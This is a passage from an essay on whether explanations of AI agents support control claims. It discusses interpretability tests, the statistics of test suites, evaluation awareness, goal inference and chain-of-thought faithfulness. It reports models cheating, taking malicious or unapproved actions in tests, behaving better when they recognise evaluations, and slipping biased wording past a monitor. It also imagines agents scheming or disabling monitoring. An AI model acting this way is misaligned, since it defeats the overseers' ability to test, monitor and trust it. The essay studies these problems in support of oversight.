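hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures how complicated the explanation is. Suppose an explanation of 100 nights of deletions gives a probability of 0.9 to what the agent did on nearly every night. It gives only 0.1 to what the agent did on 14 March, when it deleted a folder that someone had opened an hour earlier. Adding "except on 14 March" raises that 0.1 to 0.9, which gains log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. But it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to pick out one night in 100, so the score falls and the exception isn't worth adding. If an exception of the same length, such as "except during software updates", covered five odd nights, it would gain nearly 16 bits and be well worth adding.

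Scientists are usually right to distrust an exception that covers a single night, but doing so can be dangerous when the goal is control, because 14 March may have been the only night when the monitoring was down.

Several of the other virtues matter directly for control. An imprecise explanation such as "the agent sometimes deletes things" will never be wrong, but the company can't use it to decide what to guard against. Fruitfulness comes closest to what a control claim needs, but its definition covers whatever data arrive later, and those may come from more ordinary nights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve their top mark for methods that reward success even on test cases chosen to expose an explanation's errors. This is closer to Hubinger's worst case, although the test cases still have to resemble the original data.

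General laws and connections between distant facts mainly make an explanation more useful to science. They might help when the developer replaces the model with a new version, but the company doesn't need to know how other agents work to control this one. Connecting many facts can also mislead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of conspiracy theories, which connect many facts very well but only by adding a lot of complexity.

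Simplicity matters for control if a person has to use the explanation. A record of every calculation a network makes on one input is accurate, precise and causal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept it as a valid explanation but call it a poor one, because it compresses nothing and predicts nothing new. Staff deciding at night whether to halt the agent couldn't use such a record. An automatic monitor could handle a long explanation, but it would still need one that applied to more than a single past input.

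Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea of a single right way to divide a network into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has a unique ideal explanation, which researchers should try to match. But they agree that the precision required depends on the purpose, and that someone who wants a guarantee may need more than someone who wants to steer. Two different descriptions of the agent would serve the company equally well if staff could use either one to predict correctly what any change they asked about would do.

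### Six tests

The six tests below summarize these standards as they apply to claims of control. Nobody devised the standards specifically for such claims, and no single author proposes the list in this form.

1. Is the explanation faithful? It should describe the steps that the system really takes, and not just steps that would lead to the same outputs.
2. Is it complete? It should leave out nothing that could change the behaviour in question.
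3. Is it right about situations that nobody has tested?
4. Does it tell people what to change, and what else the change will affect?
5. Does it remain valid if the system behaves differently when people test it?
6. Can the people who rely on it check it?

Suppose the developer gives the company this explanation of the agent's deletions:

> When a disk is more than 90% full, the network scores each folder by multiplying its size in gigabytes by the number of days since anyone opened it. Any folder with "backup" in its name scores zero. The agent deletes the folder with the highest score.

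The explanation picks the right folder on 998 of 1,000 test jobs. On one nearly full server, the scores look like this:

| Folder | Size (GB) | Days since opened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer invoices | 40 | 400 | 16,000 |
| Monitoring logs | 100 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Temporary files | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Backup copies | 500 | 200 | 0 |

The agent deletes the invoices, as predicted, but so far the company has only a correlation between the formula and the agent's choices. Perhaps the agent ignores the dates and looks for years in the folders' names, which usually agree with the dates. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate three questions: whether A is correlated with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. They warn that evidence that answers one question doesn't answer the next.

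To check whether the explanation is faithful, the company can give a recently opened folder a false date and see whether the agent now deletes it. To show that the network computes a score, researchers would also have to find the score among the activations, change it, and see whether the agent's choice changes as the formula predicts. But Joshi and colleagues, discussing similar experiments on why models refuse harmful requests, say that such a result shows that the change has an effect under the tested conditions, not that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal.

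The two failures in 1,000 suggest that the explanation isn't complete. Suppose that on both jobs the agent came across a write-protected folder, gave itself administrator rights and deleted several folders at once. The formula includes neither write protection nor administrator rights, so it fails on the jobs the company most needs to understand. The developer could add a clause about them, but the company would still want to know whether anything else is missing. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that answering even one question about a network perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer, which the commenter considers unattainable.

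Suppose the company installs a new server that has no record of when anyone last opened its folders. If the network treats a blank as zero days, every folder scores zero. If it treats a blank as a very long time, the biggest folder without "backup" in its name gets the highest score. Both possibilities fit the 1,000 test jobs equally well, so the company can't use the explanation to predict what the agent will do. A fuller explanation would cover how the network handles missing dates, and the company could check the resulting prediction on a spare machine.

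The formula is more useful for planning repairs. It implies that halving every score would change nothing, because the order would stay the same, and that forcing the invoices' score to zero would stop the agent from deleting them. It also predicts a side effect. The agent would delete the monitoring logs instead, because the disk would still be full. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, lists interventions with predicted side effects among its aims. But the formula covers only which folder the agent deletes. If the network also uses the score to decide which folders to copy each night, forcing a score to zero will change the backups too, and the formula gives the company no reason to check them.

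All of the evidence for the formula comes from tests, so the agent may still follow a different rule when it judges that nobody is watching. Looking inside the network during those tests might not reveal the other rule, because the parts that carry it out may stay inactive until the agent makes that judgment. A better explanation would show what the network does with information about being observed, and that this information cannot affect the delete command.

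The company also has to decide whether to believe the developer's analysis. Lan and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit this kind of work, partly because small choices can change the result. For example, measuring probabilities instead of the raw scores they are calculated from can change which parts of a network look most important. An auditor could repeat the analysis on randomly chosen jobs instead of the developer's own examples, and could also run it on a copy of the network with scrambled weights. If the method finds a folder score in the scrambled copy too, it would probably find one anywhere. Lan and colleagues caution that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The check with scrambled weights also requires access to the weights, which most companies that sell access to their models keep secret.

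## Is predicting a system's behaviour enough?

A company that can't get an AI agent's weights can still run the agent many times and count how often it does something. If the agent has never deleted customer data in testing, the company can predict that it won't next month. The prediction rests on the explanation that the agent behaves this way because it and similar systems always have.

Predictions of this kind can be very accurate. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, without knowing that the Earth's shadow causes them. Their forecasts worked because the motions of the Earth and moon stayed nearly the same. The company, however, will give its agent new permissions, new servers and eventually a new model, so the agent's past behaviour is a guide to its future behaviour only if those changes don't affect how it acts.

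### What a clean record proves

Developers usually collect such a record with a test suite, a fixed set of tasks with a way of grading the results. As before, an agent with a failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests in a row. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

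After 10,000 clean tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, copies of the agent would fail 300,000 times in a billion actions. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that it is. An agent that fails once in 100,000 actions has a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would then fail about 10,000 times in a billion actions. To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion actions, the company would need 3 billion clean tests, or a way to estimate the rate from the network's structure instead of by counting failures.

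The formula also holds only if the tests are independent and the graders notice every failure. If the suite consists of 100 scenarios with 100 small variations each, and the agent acts the same way in every variation, the company learns about as much as it would from 100 tests, and the limit is 3%. If the graders catch only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

### Forecasting one model from another

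Real use provides far more data than any test suite, but only about models that people already use. Developers therefore look for patterns that hold from one model to the next. In pre-training, for example, the loss L falls smoothly as computation C increases, roughly following the power law L = aC⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Developers can measure a and b on small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it. But the loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and two models with the same loss can treat a customer's backups very differently.

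OpenAI has tried to forecast particular kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A grading model counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. The researchers compared these counts with the newer model's behaviour after release.

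The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

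The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the method didn't beat this forecast overall, but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The method can also miss very rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, the value of 3/n for 100,000 conversations. A failure just below that rate would occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies.

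Developers have to simulate an agent's tools as well as its conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff, in which another model supplied the tools' responses. A monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When a third model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfect.

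### When the tests don't resemble the use

This arithmetic depends on the tests being a fair sample of what the agent will meet in use. Suppose one action in a million happens in a situation that no test reproduces, and the agent always fails in that situation. A billion actions would then include 1,000 failures, even if the agent had passed 10 billion tests.

Astra's results show that good behaviour in one test can be a poor predictor of behaviour in another. OpenAI gave the model extremely difficult cybersecurity problems and planted an easier target nearby that it had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked the planted target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI warned that this didn't establish how Astra would treat other boundaries. The UK's AI Security Institute then ran a different simulation in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra took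 malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs.

The situations that matter most for control are also the hardest to test. Carlsmith points out that fewer tests are safe as models improve. A long conversation with a tester is harmless if the model has ordinary powers of persuasion, but not if it can manipulate almost anyone. Other tests, such as jobs that take many months, are safe but too slow for developers to run enough of them to learn much.

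Developers sometimes have to revise conclusions they drew from earlier records. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

### Models that recognise tests

Astra often considered whether the Institute's environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. The Institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. It noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do.

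The problem was already serious in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests. Neel Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had recognised the tests, and that Anthropic's researchers had to suppress this recognition inside the network before they could measure its behaviour properly.

Later models recognise tests more often. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than its earlier models did. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added that models don't always put this awareness into words, so its staff also examine the network's internal states. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, they judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In the essay *Anthropic should measure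 the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) relays these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's models show the same trend. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios, with 41% at one setting for how long Astra reasons and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI has since reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

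Experiments show that recognising a test can change what a model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes work in which researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested, and its covert misbehaviour increased. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied behaved worse in tests than in use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the evaluation's true purpose and naming a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

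*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added a single line announcing a benchmark of the agent's behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The added line also hints at what the test is for, so the result is compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found.

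Suppose the server agent recognises half of the company's 10,000 tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do elsewhere. Only the other 5,000 tests count as evidence, so the limit doubles to 0.06%. The company could accept that if it knew the unrecognised tests covered everything that matters. But the tests the agent mistakes for real work are probably the routine ones, and it may recognise every test that offers it a chance to disable its monitoring. In that case, the company has no limit on how often the agent would disable its monitoring when given a real chance.

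### Testing for ability and testing for aims

Hubinger trusts tests of a model's abilities more than tests of its aims only because testers can first train the model on the task. Without that training, both kinds of test are reliable only if the model is not trying to mislead anyone.

Suppose the company wants to know whether its agent could break into a neighbouring network. The developer collects many worked examples of such break-ins, trains a copy of the agent on a random selection, and tests it on the rest. The agent would then have to influence how training changed its weights to keep hiding the ability. Hubinger expects this to be very difficult until models are well beyond human ability, unless developers make it easy, for instance by letting a model edit its own weights.

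When nobody can provide worked examples, the developer has to use reinforcement learning. Hubinger trusts this less because it strengthens successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds. But reinforcement learning can find a way of doing the task that no human would have demonstrated.

Neither method helps the company learn the agent's aims. If the developer trains the agent to leave its monitoring on, the company learns that the agent can be trained to do so, which it could have guessed. The company wanted to know what the agent would do by default, and the training may have changed that.

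In practice, cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at software tasks. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

Still, a good enough test of ability can support a control claim even if nobody knows the agent's aims, because an agent that can't break into a network won't do so, whatever its aims. Hubinger originally thought such tests would mostly be enough for the time being, since few models could cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That argument is getting weaker. OpenAI judges that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

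### How far experiments on behaviour can go

By changing one thing at a time and observing behaviour, researchers can find causes in Woodward's sense without looking inside the network. When the AI Security Institute told Astra more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number of runs with malicious actions fell from 60 in 499 to 2 in 500. In one of Apollo's scenarios, a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false labels would do, which puts the upper limit on the falsification rate in those conditions at 0.015%. A developer can use both results to decide what to change.

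Nanda studies the internals of neural networks, but he also values careful study of behaviour alone. He imagines a model that introduces a security flaw into important monitoring code. Before deciding how to respond, people would need to know whether the model was confused or sabotaging the code deliberately. They could start by checking whether it introduces the same flaw into code unrelated to monitoring.

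Carlsmith thinks a much larger effort of this kind could be extremely powerful. People learn about one another mainly from behaviour, but psychology experiments are slow, expensive and rightly limited by ethical rules. Researchers can run vast numbers of experiments on AI systems if these don't raise similar moral concerns. If they found that a model sometimes blackmails people, they could vary every detail of the situation to learn which ones matter. They could repeat the study after each round of training to see what had changed, and build theories that predict the results.

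Human researchers couldn't do all this alone, so the plan depends on large amounts of AI labour. Some of the tools exist. Anthropic has released Petri, in which AI agents create test environments for other models, and Bloom, which generates test suites for any trait a researcher specifies. It has also released 56 models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours, so that people can measure how often an audit finds them. A high detection rate would be encouraging, though it would cover only the kinds of flaw people know how to plant.

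Carlsmith expects AI systems to soon undergo far more behavioural testing than any human, even one in a position of great trust. He thinks people might then reasonably trust a roughly human-level AI more than they would a person to refuse a chance to take over the world. He adds that this only compares the AI with humans, who might not refuse either, and that people ultimately need the AI to be safe.

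Developers could rely this heavily on behavioural science only if human or AI graders could recognise bad behaviour when they saw it, and if the move from safe situations to dangerous ones resembled moves that researchers can study. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Its developers have trained it not to press a button that would give it more computing power, and they want to know whether it will press the button when it meets a Dolphins fan. They can keep fans of several other teams out of training, introduce them later, and check whether the AI still leaves the button alone. If it does, there is little reason to expect it to behave differently around Dolphins fans. But a first real opportunity to seize power might differ from anything in the experiments, especially if the AI has also become more capable.

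The Dolphins example also assumes that the AI isn't trying to mislead its developers, which is the assumption that worries Carlsmith most. A capable enough schemer would not press the button with any group of fans until doing so was worth the risk. He doubts that behavioural evidence alone can rule this out in advanced systems that understand their situation. If he is right, behavioural science could provide most of the evidence the company needs about an honest agent, but the company would need another kind of evidence to show that its agent is honest.

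## Do beliefs, goals and stated reasons explain what a system will do?

When a colleague deletes the wrong folder, people ask what she thought was in it and what she was trying to do. The company could likewise say that its server agent deleted the invoices because it believed nobody needed them and wanted to free up space. Staff can use this kind of explanation without knowing anything about neural networks. It is also relevant to the problem that testing left open, how to tell an honest agent from one that behaves well only while someone is watching, because the two have different goals.

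### Treating a machine as if it had beliefs

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared three ways a human opponent could predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, she works out how electricity will flow through the circuits. From the design stance, she assumes that the program will run as intended and follows its instructions by hand. From the intentional stance, she assumes that the computer knows where the pieces are, wants to win and will choose sensibly, so she looks for the best move and expects the computer to play it. The best chess computers of the time were too complex for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance.

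In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett explains why predicting people from their beliefs and goals works so well. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do by tracking particles. They can foresee every finger movement a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors, but they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. A person who overhears a woman on the phone telling her husband to bring wine when he comes home with his boss can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martians need an enormous calculation to predict the same thing.

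The server agent can delete a folder with a command, a script or a request to another program. The explanation "it wants to free up space" covers all three methods and implies that if one is blocked, the agent will try another. The company would learn much less from a list of the commands the agent has used so far.

Dennett called predictions based on a system's beliefs and goals "very precarious". They depend on attributing the right goals and information to the system, and on one action being clearly best. They also fail wherever the system has a design flaw, and someone using this approach, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, gets no warning of such flaws. When a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them the person really holds.

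The method can also make correct predictions that are of no use. A lectern behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is, but everyone already knew it would stay there. Attributing beliefs or wishes to a system is worthwhile only if it lets people make predictions they couldn't otherwise make.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it does. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf, in which every player has a hidden role and most are trying to find out who the werewolf is, and social science experiments whose results the model had to guess. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. From some of the answers they estimated a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree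 of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

The chance of a yes therefore rises steadily with z. If the server agent's threshold for deleting a folder were a 0.9 belief that nobody needs it, and β were 2, the agent would delete the folder 82% of the time at a belief of 0.95 and 16% of the time at 0.8.

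For highly capable models, predictions based on one number ranked the answers correctly in 80–95% of comparisons and accounted for 60–90% of the variation. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even in an area and a style of question that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. So the intentional stance seems to become more useful as models improve, at least for beliefs. But many of the prompts specified a goal, and the company needs to know what goals its agent pursues when nobody has given it any.

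### Two goals that fit the same record

The agent's goal might be to keep a working backup of the customers' data, or it might be to keep the backup light on the staff's dashboard green. Achieving the goal earns 1 point a night, and rerunning a failed backup subtracts 0.1 points for effort. On 1,000 nights, the first backup failed, the light turned red, and the agent ran the backup again. On a later night, the backup fails but the light is stuck on green.

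| Situation | Action | Value if the goal is a backup | Value if the goal is a green light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light works | Rerun | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Light works | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Light stuck on green | Rerun | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Light stuck on green | Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

Both goals predict every choice on the first 1,000 nights. By Bayes' rule, the record can shift the odds between them only if it is more probable under one goal than the other. It is equally probable under both, so if the company began by thinking the two goals equally likely, it should still think so after 1,000 such nights or a million. Yet on the new night, an agent with one goal reruns the backup, and an agent with the other leaves the customers without one.

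The company can tell these two agents apart by making the light get stuck during a test, if it thinks of doing so and the agent doesn't recognise the test. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that no amount of testing would solve. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to other agents too.

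They assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy π, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. They divide the agent into a reward function R, which gives the value it places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour:

p(R) = π

The observer cannot identify the reward function R from the policy π alone, because every reward function is compatible with π. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces π would fit any of them.

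Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Three explanations then do very well:

- The agent values nothing and just follows π.
- It values doing exactly what π prescribes, and always takes the action it values most.
- It values avoiding exactly those actions, and always takes the action it values least.

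Each needs only a few more instructions than π itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify both what she wants and all the ways she fails to pursue it sensibly. They don't prove that it is longer, since nobody has a formal definition of a realistic account.

Even a realistic account has an equally simple opposite. Define the planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

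(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An agent that wants to protect data and plans fairly well behaves exactly like one that wants to destroy data and plans correspondingly badly. Written as a formula, the second explanation is only two minus signs longer than the first.

The competing explanations agree about everything an unchanged agent will do, so someone who only wants to forecast its behavior can ignore the difference between them. The difference matters when developers change the agent. If they replace its planner with a better one, q, the first agent will follow q(R) and protect the data better than before, while the second will follow q(−R) and destroy it.

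People don't consider the reversed story about a colleague. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it, and that nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone. Dennett's rule, which is to attribute the goals a system ought to have, is one of these assumptions. He defended it for living things on the grounds that natural selection tends to produce creatures that pursue what they need. The company would need some other reason to apply the rule to a network trained by gradient descent.

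The behaviour may also have no goal behind it in the ordinary sense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

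Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case in a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Its training rewarded a bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor missed. That could be a plan to evade the monitor or a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but they say someone would have to investigate.

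The two explanations call for different fixes. If the server agent disables monitoring programs out of habit, the company can look for the conditions that trigger the habit. If the agent does so to avoid being watched, it will probably look for another way once the company blocks that one. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who want reliable examples of deliberate deception for testing detectors, doubt that current models always have beliefs and goals definite enough to settle such cases.

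### Reading thoughts from the inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, but a developer can also see the activations and weights. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposes using them for "thought logging". A thought logger would use the computational facts about an AI system, and facts about its surroundings if necessary, to list the system's attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the backups are out of date". Believing it, wanting it to be true and thinking it 80% likely are three different attitudes.

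Chalmers argues that identifying the concepts active in a network isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents a coming war, people need to know whether it expects the war or wants it. In a form close to the one he suggests, part of the server agent's log might read:

> Goal: disk 3 has 50 GB free.
>
> Judgment (probability 0.97): deleting the invoices will free 50 GB.
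>
> Judgment (probability 0.9): nobody needs the invoices.
>
> Goal: I delete the invoices.

Staff could use such a log to correct the agent's mistaken judgment about the invoices, or to stop the agent before it acted on that judgment. A more ambitious version would also record which attitudes led to which others, and which parts of the network were responsible.

Nobody can yet build a tool that identifies an AI system's beliefs and goals from its internal states. Building one would require a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a goal about one thing and not another. Philosophers have mostly tried to base such a theory on information or use. In the information approach, a state represents cats if it tends to occur when cats are present, while in the use approach, it represents cats if it leads the system to act in ways directed at cats. Chalmers reports that neither approach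 seems sufficient alone, and that no theory is close to complete.

A thought logger would also have to detect propositions that nobody thought to look for, whereas many existing methods check for ones that researchers chose in advance. Those methods have mostly dealt with beliefs, so it isn't clear how to extend them to goals. Chalmers thinks the work will take decades.

Some philosophers object that AI systems can't have beliefs because they have no minds. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining beliefs and goals so broadly that even a thermostat has a goal. He thinks beliefs and goals in this broad sense are enough to explain and predict what a system does. He accepts that a description of the system's algorithm will often predict better. But people may be unable to follow that description, and it wouldn't give the system's reasons.

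The hardest part of using a log of a system's beliefs and goals to support a control claim may be deciding what to leave out. The log can't list everything, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests that the log could include only attitudes that are currently active. In a network, active attitudes are in the activations and inactive ones are in the weights. A log of active attitudes during routine work would therefore omit a goal that becomes active only when the system notices that its monitoring is down.

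### The character a model plays

There may be a reason to expect language models to have roughly human goals. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic argue that a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training, which rewards it for predicting text that people wrote. To predict what a character in a story will do next, the network has to model what that character believes and wants. Post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

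On this account, it makes sense to explain an AI assistant by its beliefs and goals, just as it does with Hamlet, because they belong to the character. Such explanations don't establish whether the network that produces the character has beliefs or goals of its own.

The account also gives a rule for predicting the effects of training: ask what sort of character would have given the response that the developers rewarded, and expect the model to become more like that character. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, and it began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world. This is surprising if training teaches only a way of writing code. It is less surprising if training provides evidence about who is writing. By Bayes' rule,

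P(character | response) ∝ P(response | character) × P(character)

With some invented numbers, a single piece of insecure code would have this effect:

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 20% | 50% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 90% | 25% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have written it, so the probabilities would hardly change. This fits what researchers found when they added such a request to the training examples and kept the code the same: the model didn't become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They think it goes too far to say that training is only this kind of updating.

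The company could use the account to decide how its agent should protect confidential instructions. Training the agent to say it doesn't know what the instructions are would reward a lie, and Marks and colleagues would expect the agent to become more willing to lie in general. They would prefer an agent that says it can't reveal the instructions.

Behaviour utterly unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against the account, as would signs that the network pursues goals when it isn't writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues mostly see no such signs. Outside the usual chat format, Claude models tend to continue a text much as a purely pre-trained network would. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it likes (working out the odds of a dice roll) and one it dislikes (helping to poison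 a city's water). It wrote "heads", which would give it the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the pre-trained network it came from typically gave the two results about equal probability.

The user held the coin, so a model that was only playing the Assistant should not have favoured either side. Marks and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes.

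They attribute other oddities to the network's limited ability. They compare a model that gives 9.11 as greater than 9.9 to a novelist who gives a character the wrong boiling point for water because she doesn't know the right one. This is plausible, but almost any strange behaviour could be explained this way, so the account is too easy to vary by Deutsch's standard.

Even perfect knowledge of the character might not be enough to predict what the system will do. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole misleads its users, but a log of either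 character's thoughts would contain no intention to deceive.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI assistant's behaviour comes from the character the network plays, called the Assistant. The possibilities range from a network that only simulates and has no aims to one that has alien aims and plays the Assistant for as long as that serves them. The researchers think much heavier post-training could produce goals that belong to no character. But post-training grew a great deal in 2025, and they hadn't noticed that explaining behaviour through the character had become less reliable.

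### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the server agent writes "disk 3 is nearly full and this folder looks temporary" before it deletes the folder. The company can read this text without further analysis, and it may mention goals and probabilities, but it explains the deletion only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning that led the agent to delete the folder.

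Researchers can use hints to check whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again and add that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and they look for any mention of it in the written reasoning. If 200 of 1,000 answers switched to the hinted option and 60 of those explanations mentioned the hint, the model would have disclosed it in 30% of the switches. In a careful version, they also repeat the questions without a hint, because some answers change by chance.

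Chalmers cites work from 2023 in which models often gave false reasons for their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1, gave substantially more faithful reasons than models without that training. But the comparison covered only one set of exam questions and only hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

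Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting anything, by looking for contradictions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes to the reverse question, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning models are generally more faithful in such tests too, but not entirely. In a clearer example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised.

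The hint test is demanding partly because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. But it may be able to multiply two long numbers only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, because a network has a fixed number of layers for each fragment of text it produces. The text is then part of how it reaches the answer. If the model has effectively settled on an answer before it starts writing, the text may only be a plausible explanation that played no part in producing it.

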